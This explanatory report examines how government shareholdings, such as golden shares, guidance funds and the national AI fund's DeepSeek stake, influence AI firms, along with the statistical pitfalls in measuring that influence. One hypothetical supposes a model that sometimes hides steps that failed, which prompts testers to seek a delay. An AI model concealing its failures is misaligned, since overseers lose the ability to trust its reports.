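# How state equity stakes steer the priorities of AI firms in China and elsewhere

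## What shares give a government, and how to tell whether they change a firm

State equity is the ownership of company shares by a government, or by a fund or agency that a government controls. In AI, these companies train models or supply the chips, minerals and electricity that training needs. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) matched Chinese investment deals from 2015 to 2019 with company registers and found that state bodies were the leading investors in venture capital and private equity, which buy stakes in companies not listed on a stock exchange.

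The United States began buying shares in companies as industrial policy later, in 2025. For decades before that, Washington had given strategic industries grants and loans, and had taken shares mostly in emergencies such as the 2008 financial crisis. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government has committed about $10 billion in exchange for shares, most of it in the chipmaker Intel. Supporters hope for secure supply chains and a return for taxpayers. Critics expect officials to push companies into decisions that suit politics better than business. The critics' worry and much of the supporters' hope depend on ownership changing what a company does. Whether it can depends first on the terms of the shares.

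### Money and power

A share normally gives its holder cash-flow rights, which are a claim on profits and on the value of the shares, and control rights, which are the power to vote, appoint directors, veto decisions or demand information. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023) grants both, entitling shareholders to draw proceeds, take part in important decisions and help choose managers. With ordinary shares, both grow in proportion to the stake, so a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the dividends and votes. Lawyers can separate the two, however, and usually do in government deals.

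Votes give a government limited power over a company. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board of directors sets strategy, hires and fires executives, and needs shareholders' consent only for some major transactions, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. A government with 10% of the votes cannot order the company to do anything. It can help elect directors, each of whom has one vote on the board and can see its papers. But directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, so even a government's nominee is not allowed to simply carry out the government's wishes.

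A shareholder's right to veto a particular decision need not depend on the size of its holding. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a company promise a shareholder by contract that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's approval. Governments have used a similar device since the 1980s, the golden share, which is a tiny holding with special powers. When Britain sold off its utilities and defence companies, ministers often kept one share with power to block a takeover or appoint a director, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*. The Chinese version, officially a "special management share", is usually about 1% of a firm's main operating company in China. State bodies hold such shares in several internet platforms, including one at TikTok's parent, ByteDance, that was covered in a report in the NZ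 Herald.

Information rights get less attention than vetoes, but they matter a good deal when a firm's main asset is technical knowledge. US rules on foreign investment, as reproduced by FindLaw, treat a small stake in a sensitive firm as more than passive if it gives the investor access to unpublished technical information, a board or observer seat, or a role in substantive decisions beyond voting its shares.

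A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays off if the share price rises, but its terms can also make a particular decision expensive for the firm, as the example below shows.

The state often invests in AI firms as a limited partner in a fund, so it owns no shares in the firms itself. It supplies money, and a general partner manages the fund, picks the companies and votes the shares. A fund of funds adds another layer. Suppose a state body supplies half the money in one fund, which supplies 40% of the money in a second, which buys 10% of an AI company. The state then has a 2% economic interest in the company (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1) and no votes.

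On paper, a government that invests in a fund as a limited partner is a passive investor. Under the US rule in eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign limited partner counts as having no control only if it cannot approve or block investments, cannot unilaterally dismiss the manager or set the manager's pay, and cannot receive unpublished technical information. The same test can also be applied to a government investing at home. In practice, however, Colonnelli and colleagues report that Chinese government partners often restrict what a fund may buy after they have invested, to favour certain firms, places or sectors.

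### One percent with a veto, ten percent without

A hypothetical AI developer, Dunmore, has 100 million shares at $10 each and nine directors. In one version, the state owns 1% of Dunmore and appoints one director, and the company needs the state's written consent to move its headquarters or jobs abroad, close its main laboratory, buy a domestic rival or cut its promised investment. These powers loosely follow those the US president holds at the steelmaker US Steel, as described in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025). In the other version, the state owns 10% of Dunmore, has no board seat, and must vote as the board recommends unless a proposal would breach the deal or damage the company's relations with the government. These terms imitate those in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's notice to investors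 about its own deal.

| Decision at Dunmore | State with 1%, a director and vetoes | State with a passive 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 million in dividends | Receives $0.2 million | Receives $2 million |
| Elect the board | Appoints one director of nine | Backs the board's nominees |
| Replace the chief executive | One vote in nine | No say |
| Move the headquarters abroad | Can refuse | No say, short of an exception |
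| Close the main laboratory | Can refuse | No say |
| Sign a police surveillance contract | One vote in nine, if it reaches the board | No say |
| Delay a new model for more safety tests | One vote in nine, if it reaches the board | No say |
| See unpublished test results | Its director sees what the board sees | No right to them |

The larger holding is ten times the size of the other, but it gives the state less power in almost every row except dividends. Neither holding lets the state force a police contract on Dunmore, because a veto can only block decisions. An official can, however, bargain with a veto, for example by agreeing to the closure of a laboratory in return for something not on the list.

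The two shareholders also have different incentives. Suppose closing the laboratory would save Dunmore $50 million. Blocking the closure would cost the 1% holder $500,000 and the 10% holder, if it had the power to block it, $5 million. The smaller a shareholder's stake, the less it loses by using a veto. At US Steel, the government may have no money at stake. A former Justice Department official told S&P Global (2025) that the government's share would involve no equity and would "just be the hook to get the director".

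The state's 10% holding could also come with a warrant to buy 5 million new shares at $10 each, but only if Dunmore gives up majority ownership of its chip unit. If the share price were $16 and the board went ahead with such a sale, the state could pay $50 million for shares worth nearly $79 million, and the other shareholders would bear most of the difference. The state would still have no say over the sale, but the board would have a reason to drop it. Intel's deal includes a similar warrant, which discourages the company from letting its stake in its chip-manufacturing business fall below 51%.

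### Four routes of steering

From here on, "steering" means a change in what a firm does that would not have happened without the state's stake. It can happen in four ways.

A government's most basic influence comes from choosing which firms get money. A company with state capital can hire, buy computing power and outlast rivals, so it can do more of what it was already doing without the government having to instruct it.

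A government can also influence a firm by attaching conditions to its funding, such as where the firm must put a laboratory or how much it must invest. These conditions have the most force before the money arrives, when the firm most needs it.

Votes and vetoes are the route people usually have in mind, and they leave the clearest traces, such as a director's dissent or a refused consent. Counting those traces will understate the effect, because managers may never propose something they know the state can refuse. ECGI recounts that Europe's top court took this last route, anticipation, into account in its long dispute with Germany over special rights at Volkswagen, holding that even unused golden-share powers restrict the movement of capital. Anticipation can also begin before the state has any stake, when a founder shapes the business to attract a state fund.

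Governments can influence firms without owning shares in them. Regulation sets rules for a whole industry, government procurement rewards firms that make what officials want, and export controls determine who may sell abroad. CSIS notes that the US government takes a portion of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for permitting those sales. It holds no shares in either company. Chinese company law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies, another channel of influence that doesn't require shares. Even in China's state-owned enterprises, the Party's control rests mainly on political mechanisms, according to Board Agenda's *The politics and geopolitics of controlling shareholders* (2023).

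The practical test is whether the government could have got the same result without owning a stake in the firm, and often it could. According to research that ECGI summarises, European governments gave up golden shares more readily where an industry regulator or foreign-investor screening already protected the same interests. But a share can make the government's influence last longer. Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) describes golden shares as a move from approval before a deal to supervision after it.

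The test is harder to apply when a government takes a stake in a firm and grants it a permission at the same time. The Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025) presents the media scholar Angela Xiao Wu's argument that private Chinese platforms conceded some decision-making powers to the state to obtain news data, a key business asset. If such a platform then changes its news feed, either the share or the licence could be the cause. Ordinary shareholders face a similar problem. Intel warned its investors that the US government would be a large owner with "substantial additional powers with respect to the laws and regulations" that affect the company.

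### Steering towards what

Three kinds of priorities recur in arguments about state ownership of AI firms, and they tend to conflict. Security priorities are military, intelligence, policing and supply-chain aims. Control priorities are about political control over what people may publish, read and do. (Control rights, by contrast, are powers over a company.) Safety priorities are about preventing harm that AI systems themselves cause, for instance by acting against their operators' instructions.

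Suppose the army wants Dunmore's new model this month, but Dunmore's testers want six more weeks because the model sometimes hides steps that failed. A state-appointed director persuades the board to deliver now. The decision serves security and harms safety, so a writer could fairly say that the state made the firm more or less responsible, depending on which aim the writer had in mind.

### The gap that was already there

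Suppose a researcher wants to know whether state stakes push AI firms into police work. A state fund has bought shares in 50 of 100 firms. The researcher counts how many firms in each group sold to the police before the purchases, and how many did a few years after.

| Firms selling to the police | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 state-backed firms | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| 50 other firms | 5 | 10 | +5 |
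| Gap | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Anyone who looks only at the "after" column will see three times as many police suppliers among the state-backed firms, a raw gap of 20, and may well conclude that the state's money turned them towards surveillance. But the whole gap existed before the state bought a single share. That is a selection effect: a difference between state-backed and other firms that predates the investment. The standard remedy, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

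(30 − 25) − (10 − 5) = 0

The estimated effect of the stake is zero.

Firms also select their investors. Colonnelli and colleagues ran an experiment with a Chinese industry service that introduces fund managers to investors. They asked 688 leading managers to rate 20 invented investor profiles, some with government ties, and 43% responded. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the service would use their ratings to make real introductions. On average they disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference in their decisions. The best-performing private managers disliked them most, while managers whose own firms were government-owned did not mind. AI companies may feel differently from fund managers. If they feel the same, state-backed firms will tend to be those that are comfortable with the state or short of other offers, whatever the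 state does after investing.

The zero in the table depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the stakes, which nobody can check directly. Economists call this parallel trends. In the example, it means that the number of police suppliers among the 50 chosen firms would have risen by five anyway. The assumption can hold even if the fund strongly favoured police suppliers when it chose firms. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the method tolerates selection bias as long as the bias is the same size before and after.

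The parallel-trends assumption would break if the fund chose firms for where they are heading, as it might. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, prove that the assumption holds for every way of choosing firms on given information only if that information does not predict how the firms would have changed without the investment. A fund that picks companies because their founders once worked for the police satisfies the assumption, provided such companies were not going to change any faster than others. If it picks companies because they are about to win police tenders, its stakes will look more powerful than they are. If it rescues firms whose police business is drying up, its stakes will look less powerful than they are, and an estimate of zero could hide a real effect. Outside events also break the assumption if they affect one group more than the other,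 as a camera-buying programme would in the province where most of the state-backed firms are located.

The estimated effect of a state stake depends on the scale used to measure change. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) works out when the parallel trends assumption survives a change of units, and notes that it may hold for plain numbers and fail for proportions, or the reverse. Both groups here gained five firms that sell to the police, which suggests that the stake had no effect. But among the other firms, the number of sellers doubled from 5 to 10. Had it also doubled among the state-backed firms, from 25, all 50 would now sell to the police, and the stake would seem to have held 20 of them back. Doubling is an unrealistic forecast for a group that starts at half, so it makes more sense to look at the firms that were not yet selling. Among the other firms, 5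 of these 45 began to sell, or 11%. The same rate among the 25 state-backed firms not yet selling gives about 3 new sellers, against the actual 5, so the stake added 2. The estimate can therefore be zero, minus 20 or plus 2, and the researcher has to defend the choice of scale.

Anticipation is a separate problem. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that it is common where governments announce a policy before starting it, as they often do with investment funds. Suppose 6 of the 25 early police suppliers took up the work to attract the fund's investment. Without the fund, 19 firms would have been suppliers at the start, and adding the comparison group's increase of 5 would have brought the total to 24. The fund's true effect is then 6 firms, though the table shows none. Imitation can also hide the fund's effect. If 3 of the 5 new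 sellers in the comparison group were hoping for state money in the next round, that group no longer shows what would have happened without the fund.

Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the investment. Roth and colleagues recommend caution, since such checks often miss real differences, and two groups can move together for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the investment. In an example they borrow, boys and girls grow at much the same pace until about 13 and then diverge, but this is not evidence that bar mitzvahs make boys taller.

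Chance could also hide an effect. If five firms in each group began selling to the police and none stopped, the difference between the groups would be zero, with a 95% margin of error of about six firms either way. A sample this small could easily miss an effect that doubled the number of new police suppliers.

Even a precise estimate of zero effect would not rule out the state steering the industry by helping some firms grow. The count is the same for a firm that sells ten cameras as for one that sells a million. If the state's money let its 50 firms grow to twice the size of their rivals, a larger share of the industry's work would be for the police, even if no firm had changed its line of business.

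The best-known stakes each involve a single chipmaker or platform, so the evidence has to come from the timing of events rather than from comparing many firms. That evidence is strongest where the share forbids something specific. Golden shares in Britain's privatised electricity companies capped any investor's votes at 15%. Once those shares expired, buyers acquired all but one of the twelve regional companies within two years, according to a study for the European Commission cited by ECGI. Because a cap on votes is designed to block takeovers, it is easy to infer that the shares had been preventing them. It is much harder to tell whether a 1% state stake made a platform more cautious about the news, since its regulator may have become stricter in the same months.

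## Chinese government guidance funds and the AI firms they choose

China's guidance funds are government investment funds that draw in other capital and invest, directly or through other funds, in industries the state favours. Between 2000 and 2023 they invested about $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). With that many funded firms, researchers can at least compare them with firms that did not take state money, whereas a golden share in one platform is only a single case.

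### From a city budget to a company's shares

In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) used hundreds of Chinese audits, interviews and policy documents to work out how the funds operate. A ministry, province or city creates a fund and announces how much it should raise. The founding government contributes part of that sum, typically 20% to 30%, and seeks the rest from outside investors. Many of these investors are state-owned companies and state banks, although officials call their money "social capital", a term that suggests private money. In four provincial funds in Shandong, the government and provincial state enterprises had together provided 81% of the capital.

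A general partner then invests the money. It may be a state-owned investment company, a body created by the founding agency, or a private professional. It either buys shares in companies or puts money into sub-funds with their own managers. The founding government sets conditions on what the managers may buy. For a city, the most important condition is usually where the money is invested.

Suppose a city founds a guidance fund of 1 billion yuan and pays in 200 million. The fund puts 150 million into a 500-million-yuan sub-fund, on condition that the sub-fund invest half its money in the city. Only 30 million yuan of the sub-fund, a fifth of the guidance fund's 150 million, comes from the city's budget, but 250 million has to go to local firms. A manager who thinks the best AI companies are all in Beijing can invest the other half there, but must still invest 250 million yuan in AI companies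 that are already in the city or can be persuaded to move. Luong and colleagues cite a 2017 review of more than 60 local funds, in which many still required 50% of the money to stay local and some had dropped to 40%. A few years earlier, 70% had been normal.

These quotas hurt AI more than most industries because good AI companies cluster in a few cities. A Chinese market research firm quoted by Luong and colleagues reported that many regions had set up AI funds with few AI companies nearby, and that some fund managers had therefore invested in businesses that barely qualified.

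Officials also take part in individual deals. Zero2IPO, the research firm whose database underlies most studies of these funds, found in a 2019 survey that officials from finance or state-asset departments observed investment decisions in 31% of funds, had final approval in 29% and sat on the investment committee in 25%. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, says in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* that state money usually comes with targets for jobs, taxes, GDP and fixed assets.

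The fund eventually has to sell its shares, through a stock-market listing or to another investor, and officials may have to answer for any public money lost by then. This pushes funds towards companies that look safe. Many guidance funds exist to back young firms, but in a 2018 count from the state financial press, only 6% of their investments were at the seed stage and 19% at the start-up stage, compared with 42% in expanding companies and 31% in mature ones. Some managers avoided the risks of ownership by disguising loans as share purchases.

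### Why cities turned to shares after 2014

Chinese cities had long courted industry with subsidies. In August 2014 the national legislature amended the Budget Law to bring all local revenue and spending onto the books and to restrict local borrowing. That December the State Council, China's cabinet, stopped local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. But local officials still needed economic growth to win promotion. Buying shares through a fund let them keep supporting industry, partly with other investors' money. Wuhan's government announced in 2015 that industrial development money should go into equity investments instead of subsidies.

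Local governments also had other reasons to set up guidance funds. The economist Lan Xiaohuan, cited by KrASIA, points out that the new budget rules let higher authorities take back money that local governments had left idle for more than two years. Putting the money in a guidance fund avoided this. Luong and colleagues add that the central government encouraged the funds and that local officials copied one another.

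Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, tested the budget explanation with a version of difference-in-differences. They expected the reform to have the largest effect in cities that had relied most on subsidies. They measured each city's subsidies to industrial firms relative to GDP in 2011–13, then compared how the number of government venture deals changed between 2009 and 2021 in cities with high and low subsidies. Their data cover 415,662 investments, of which they traced 107,109 to government funds.

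Before 2014, government deals followed similar trends in cities that had subsidised heavily and cities that had subsidised lightly. Afterwards, each 1% of extra prior subsidy was associated with 0.38% more government deals. If one city had subsidised twice as heavily as another, its deals rose by about 30% relative to the other city's (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30). The effect was nearly twice as large for deals that included private funds as for deals that did not. It remained when Cheng and colleagues reweighted the cities to make heavy and light subsidisers more alike, and when they allowed each province its own trend.

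This is good evidence that tighter budgets produced more government venture capital, though across all industries and not specifically in AI. The effects of that venture capital are less clear. In the more exposed cities, fewer new firms registered, the new ones had more capital, private venture deals rose, and other inventors cited local patents more often. The number of patents granted also rose, but that result disappears once the analysis allows each province its own trend. Because those cities were also losing subsidies, these data can't separate the effects of the funds from the effects of the subsidy cuts. The drop in new firms, for example, is what one would expect if subsidies had been paying people to start them.

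### Ten trillion yuan, mostly on paper

The headline size of a guidance fund is the amount it aims to raise. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (The China Quarterly), Wei, Ang and Jia counted 1,849 funds with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan by 2021, and found that only 480 had met their targets.

| Count | Funds | Combined target | What had happened by then |
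|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues, early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) | Funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% |
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion) | 26% of funds had met their target; 34% had made any investment |
| Beraja and colleagues, mid-2023 | 1,863 | Not given | Funds had total capital of $912 billion |

The executives whom Wei and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for the shortfall. Leading private managers can raise money without the government and dislike its conditions, so the funds get weaker partners who are worse at attracting capital. One private equity executive said that governments in rich coastal provinces can raise up to 70% of a fund's target, while some northern ones contribute as little as 10% and leave the manager to find the rest. Local leaders move on after a few years, and their successors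 prefer to launch their own funds. Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign has made officials nervous about losing state assets, so they boast about the target and then hold back the cash.

Wei and colleagues found that only 34% of funds had invested, but that figure is probably too low because they relied on Zero2IPO's records, which they acknowledge have gaps. Beraja and colleagues filled many of those gaps with company registration data, and traced more than 90% of government funds' investment to companies that make goods or provide services.

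Estimates of the state's share of the whole market vary even more. Yue (2025), in Caixin Weekly, writes that government funds account for over 80% of the money in China's primary market, where companies sell new shares to investors. A partner at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital told KrASIA that state-linked investors supplied 41% of the capital in yuan funds in 2023, up from 20% in 2014. Cheng and colleagues put the government's share of deals at around 40% by the early 2020s. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since a privately managed fund with a state bank among its investors could be counted as either state or private.

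### What the state's AI firms look like

Only about a fifth of government funds' AI deals are direct purchases of a company's shares, so Beraja and colleagues had to trace the money through as many as four layers of funds. They identified AI firms by searching the business descriptions that companies file when they register for words such as "machine learning", "robotics", "big data" and "automation". This turned up 1.4 million firms, 9,623 of which government funds had backed. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, mistakenly describes all 1.4 million as recipients.

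The keywords match a broad range of companies. A maker of warehouse robots counts as an AI firm, and so does a company that put "big data" in its registration because the phrase was fashionable. Very few of the 9,623 firms can be frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

AI firms received 23% of government funds' investment and 21% of private funds'. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces have almost none, while government funds are spread roughly in line with where AI firms are located. Poorer provinces have somewhat more government funding than their number of AI firms would predict, and local funds supply a larger share of it there. China restricts internal migration, so Beraja and colleagues suggest that state funds may reach founders whom private investors would never meet.

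Performance was measured by the number of AI software products each firm had made before its first investment and by the end of 2023. The table shows how far ahead funded firms were of AI firms without venture money that were founded in the same year and province.

| Lead over unfunded AI firms | Government-backed | Privately backed |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
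| Software products by the end of 2023 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| Growth in software output | 533 percentage points | 414 percentage points |

The firms backed by government funds started weaker but grew faster in percentage terms, and Beraja and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that state funds merely waste money or reward cronies. But a small starting point makes percentage growth larger. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while a firm that goes from three to fourteen grows by only 367% but adds more than twice as many products. After controlling for age and earlier output, firms backed by private funds still lead in total output, though by less.

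The comparison also can't rule out a selection effect, because it looks at funded and unfunded firms at a single date. Beraja and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending.

Firms with investors from a government fund in their own area looked much like other government-backed firms beforehand, but by 2023 they had made about 1.7 more products, against an average of 19.5. For firms with private hometown investors, the lead was larger, at 4.8 products against an average of 24. Beraja and colleagues infer that local investors know things about local firms that outsiders can't see. That fits the private result well, but the government result is harder to interpret because a city government can also buy software from a firm it partly owns. Earlier work by some of the same economists found that government contracts for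 facial recognition spurred AI firms to innovate.

### The 71% who were already a success

The most widely repeated finding is that the government invested first in 71% of firms. Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 had attracted both government and private money, and the 71% describes only the 3,600 of these founded after 2010. Every firm in this group had private backing by definition, so the figure cannot show how often state money fails to attract private investment, and it does not mean that private investors follow the state 71% of the time.

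If the 71% holds for all 4,115 firms with both state and private backers, about 2,900 of them took state money first. Another 5,508 took state money and never got private money. So private investors followed the state into about 2,900 of 8,400 firms, or 35%. The rate is 53% in the smaller sample that Beraja and colleagues use for their statistical tests, which consists of 6,679 firms that the government backed first. A reasonable estimate is between a third and a half, though some of the more recent recipients may yet find private backers. Most private investment in AI doesn't follow the state, since firms with both kinds of backer make up only 27% of private funds' AI portfolio.

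Private money tends to follow direct state investment more than indirect investment. A firm whose hometown government fund had bought its shares directly was 21 percentage points more likely to get private money later than a firm that out-of-town government money had reached only through other funds. The gap was 17 points for direct purchases by out-of-town government funds and 7 points for indirect hometown investment. The gaps were wider among firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors respond less to the cash than to an official's deliberate choice of a firm, especially when they have little other information about it.

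Investors might read the government's choice of a firm as a sign of quality, or as a sign that the firm's connections will get it permits and contracts. Beraja and colleagues allow for the second possibility, and for corruption. Officials who buy stakes directly may also pick firms that private investors were about to back anyway. Cheng and colleagues provide some independent evidence of a real effect. Private deals rose by 0.35% for each 1% of prior subsidy in cities that the 2014 reform pushed towards government venture capital, though the study can't rule out that private money was replacing lost subsidies.

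### Managers who would rather not

Government funds may back weaker firms because officials choose them or because stronger firms turn the government down. A field experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues bears on the second possibility. The researchers asked fund managers to rate invented investors and to assume that each one already wanted to work with them, so the ratings reflect how much the managers liked an investor, not their chances of getting its money.

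SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that the average fund manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government investors. Managers disliked central government agencies most, but were neutral or slightly positive about local governments, which can speed up approvals and cut taxes. Managers who focused on new technology industries disliked government investors more than those in state-dominated industries.

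Colonnelli and colleagues found the same pattern in real deals, where government investors paired with government-owned managers about 1.6 times as often as chance would predict. Those managers earned a median annual return of 23%, compared with 31% for private managers. State money therefore tends to reach companies through managers with lower returns, which would help explain the weaker firms in Beraja and colleagues' data even if officials did not deliberately choose weak firms.

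Some strong AI start-ups have still accepted local state money. The state funds of Haidian, the Beijing district that is home to Peking and Tsinghua universities, have backed the model developers Zhipu AI and ModelBest and the chip designer Moore Threads, according to KrASIA. Haidian had some of China's best AI start-ups nearby, an advantage few other local governments have.

### What Beijing changed in 2025

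In January 2025, the State Council responded to many of these complaints with the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), a set of rules for all government investment funds. Two of the changes directly affect which firms get money.

The cabinet told evaluators to tolerate normal investment losses and to stop judging a fund only on the profit or loss of one project or one year. It also encouraged governments to exempt managers from liability if they had done due diligence and followed the rules. Venture investors expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses, so an official who must explain each failure will avoid the young companies the fund is meant to support.

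The cabinet banned governments from setting up funds to attract investment, a practice that had led cities to bid against each other for the same companies, but only "encouraged" them to reduce or drop local investment quotas. Breaches of the ban are harder to prove than quotas, because a city can easily deny that it set up a fund to lure companies, while quotas are written into contracts.

The rules also allow governments to appoint observers but bar them from using administrative powers to interfere in particular investment decisions. Counties now need approval from a higher level of government to start a fund. The cabinet also strengthened direction from above by requiring provinces to list priority investment areas and having the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, guide how local governments distribute their funds across industries. In January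 2026 the NDRC and three other departments issued follow-up measures, which *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* (Ouyang and Zhang, 2026) describes as steering the funds towards national strategies and areas where markets fall short. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that the NDRC also issued rules for evaluating where funds put their money. Together, the reforms give Beijing more say over which industries get money and reduce city officials' say over which firms get it.

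The national venture capital guidance fund, which the NDRC and the finance ministry launched on 26 December 2025, follows the new approach. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) reports that the fund has a 20-year life and must put at least 70% of its money into seed and early-stage companies. In the 2018 count, seed and start-up investments made up only 25% of guidance funds' total. Professional managers will compete to run more than 600 planned sub-funds, with no compulsory local reinvestment. The fund's preliminary deals cover several sectors, including AI. It is separate from the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which buys shares in AI companies.

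Like earlier guidance funds, the new National Venture Capital Guidance Fund has a very large target. The central government is putting in 100 billion yuan and hopes to reach 1 trillion as other investors join at each level, according to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. The money flows through three regional funds, and China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each at over 50 billion yuan. But they were registered with 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan when founded, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025). Those sums total about 122 billion yuan, or 12% of the 1 trillion target, though more may arrive as partners join.

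The three regions are the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Shenzhen and Hong Kong, where China's private venture capital is already concentrated. Dropping local quotas should let managers pick better AI companies, but it may also reduce investment in poorer provinces, which was the one thing government funds did that private funds did not. The fund is less than a year old, so it is too early to judge it by results.

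### Sector, location and pace

The strongest evidence of steering concerns location. Funds wrote local quotas into their terms, cities competed for companies until the cabinet told them to stop, and government money reached provinces that private funds had mostly ignored. However, none of these researchers counted how many AI companies moved or opened an office in a new place to get a fund's money.

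Private funds invested nearly the same share of their money in AI as government funds did, which weakens the argument that government funds steered capital into it. The comparison would be misleading if private investors were also following Beijing's announced priorities, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Cheng and colleagues did find that government funds lean more towards manufacturing than private ones. But when the 2014 reform pushed cities into venture capital, the cities' deals in services grew almost as fast as their deals in manufacturing.

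State-backed AI firms grew quickly, and many later found private investors. The funds probably contributed, since money usually helps a young company move faster, but how much of the growth they caused is unknown.

None of these studies recorded what the firms' software was for, whether officials had asked for changes to a product, what a company censored, or how much it spent on testing its models for dangerous behaviour. Beraja and colleagues counted a program that recognises faces for the police and a program that reads X-rays as one product each. Cheng and colleagues' method could be adapted to fill part of this gap by testing whether AI firms in the heavily subsidising cities sold more to the police after 2014 than firms elsewhere did. A researcher would still have to separate the city's influence as a shareholder from its influence as a customer, since in many Chinese cities the same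 government would be both.

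## The Chinese state as a direct shareholder in DeepSeek and other model developers

Most guidance-fund money reaches AI firms through other funds, so the state rarely appears on a firm's list of shareholders. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the central government set up in 2025, buys shares directly. In June 2026 it became a shareholder in DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap V3 and R1 models made it famous in early 2025. DeepSeek is only one company, but its shareholders, when they bought in and roughly what they paid are all known, which is rare for a Chinese frontier developer.

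### A chip fund's money under another name

The fund won approval on 17 January 2025 with capital of 60.06 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion. The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running* reports that a private equity firm under a Shanghai state-asset manager controls it jointly with the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. Zhang (2025) reports that the Big Fund's third phase is the only limited partner and supplied 60 billion yuan. The private equity firm, Guozhi Investment, manages the fund and presumably supplied the remaining 60 million.

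The press understandably confuses the AI fund with the Big Fund, its main backer. Before DeepSeek's first round closed, there was speculation that the Big Fund would lead it. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that this was wrong and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had put in the most. The state invested much less, through the AI fund. According to the market research firm TrendForce, nearly all the AI fund's money came from the Big Fund's third phase, which has 344 billion yuan and 19 shareholders, including the finance ministry and the largest state banks.

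The Big Fund invests in semiconductors, while the AI fund is meant for early-stage AI projects and is guided by the industry and finance ministries, according to Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Zhang adds that the AI fund's managers were especially interested in embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. DeepSeek was well past the early stage when the fund invested, as it was already worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Beijing Aijie Kexin, a chip designer founded in 2023, fits the fund's purpose better. National Business Daily's *National AI Industry Fund Buys into Aijie Kexin* (2026) reports that the fund became a shareholder in July, when the company's registered capital rose from about 5.28 million to 5.41 million yuan. If the fund took all the new shares, it owns about 2.4%.

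The rest of the fund's portfolio is harder to trace. According to Strategic Investment Watch's *AI Investments of Three National Funds* (2026), an industry ministry official told a press conference on 19 October 2026 that the fund had backed a batch of high-quality projects, but did not name them or give the sums. The fund has reportedly put 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek, about 3% of the fund's capital, so that investment is weak evidence of how it uses the other 97%.

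### June 2026: one investor outside the founder's partnership

DeepSeek refused outside capital for years and relied on funding from High-Flyer, Liang's quantitative hedge fund. It changed course in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and improve employee benefits, according to the Reuters story *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (AsiaOne, 2026).

The first round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan. *DeepSeek's Second Round Closes! Who Are the 31 Investors?* (Zheng, 2026) lists the main contributions as about 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from the internet company Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and its affiliates, and 980 million from the national fund. Other investors included the internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the venture firm IDG Capital.

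The Information, a US technology news site, reported that commercial investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, got no votes and could not sell for five years. It reported that the national fund was the only exception, buying shares in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and the freedom to sell at any time. Reuters repeated these terms but said it could not verify them.

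Company records updated in July confirm part of this. They list the national fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28% and a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, with about 8.52%, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Closes* (2026). The partners in Hangzhou Chengli are the commercial investors, and Tencent has the largest share, at just over a third. The records do not cover voting rights or lock-ups, so the account of those terms relies on The Information's sources.

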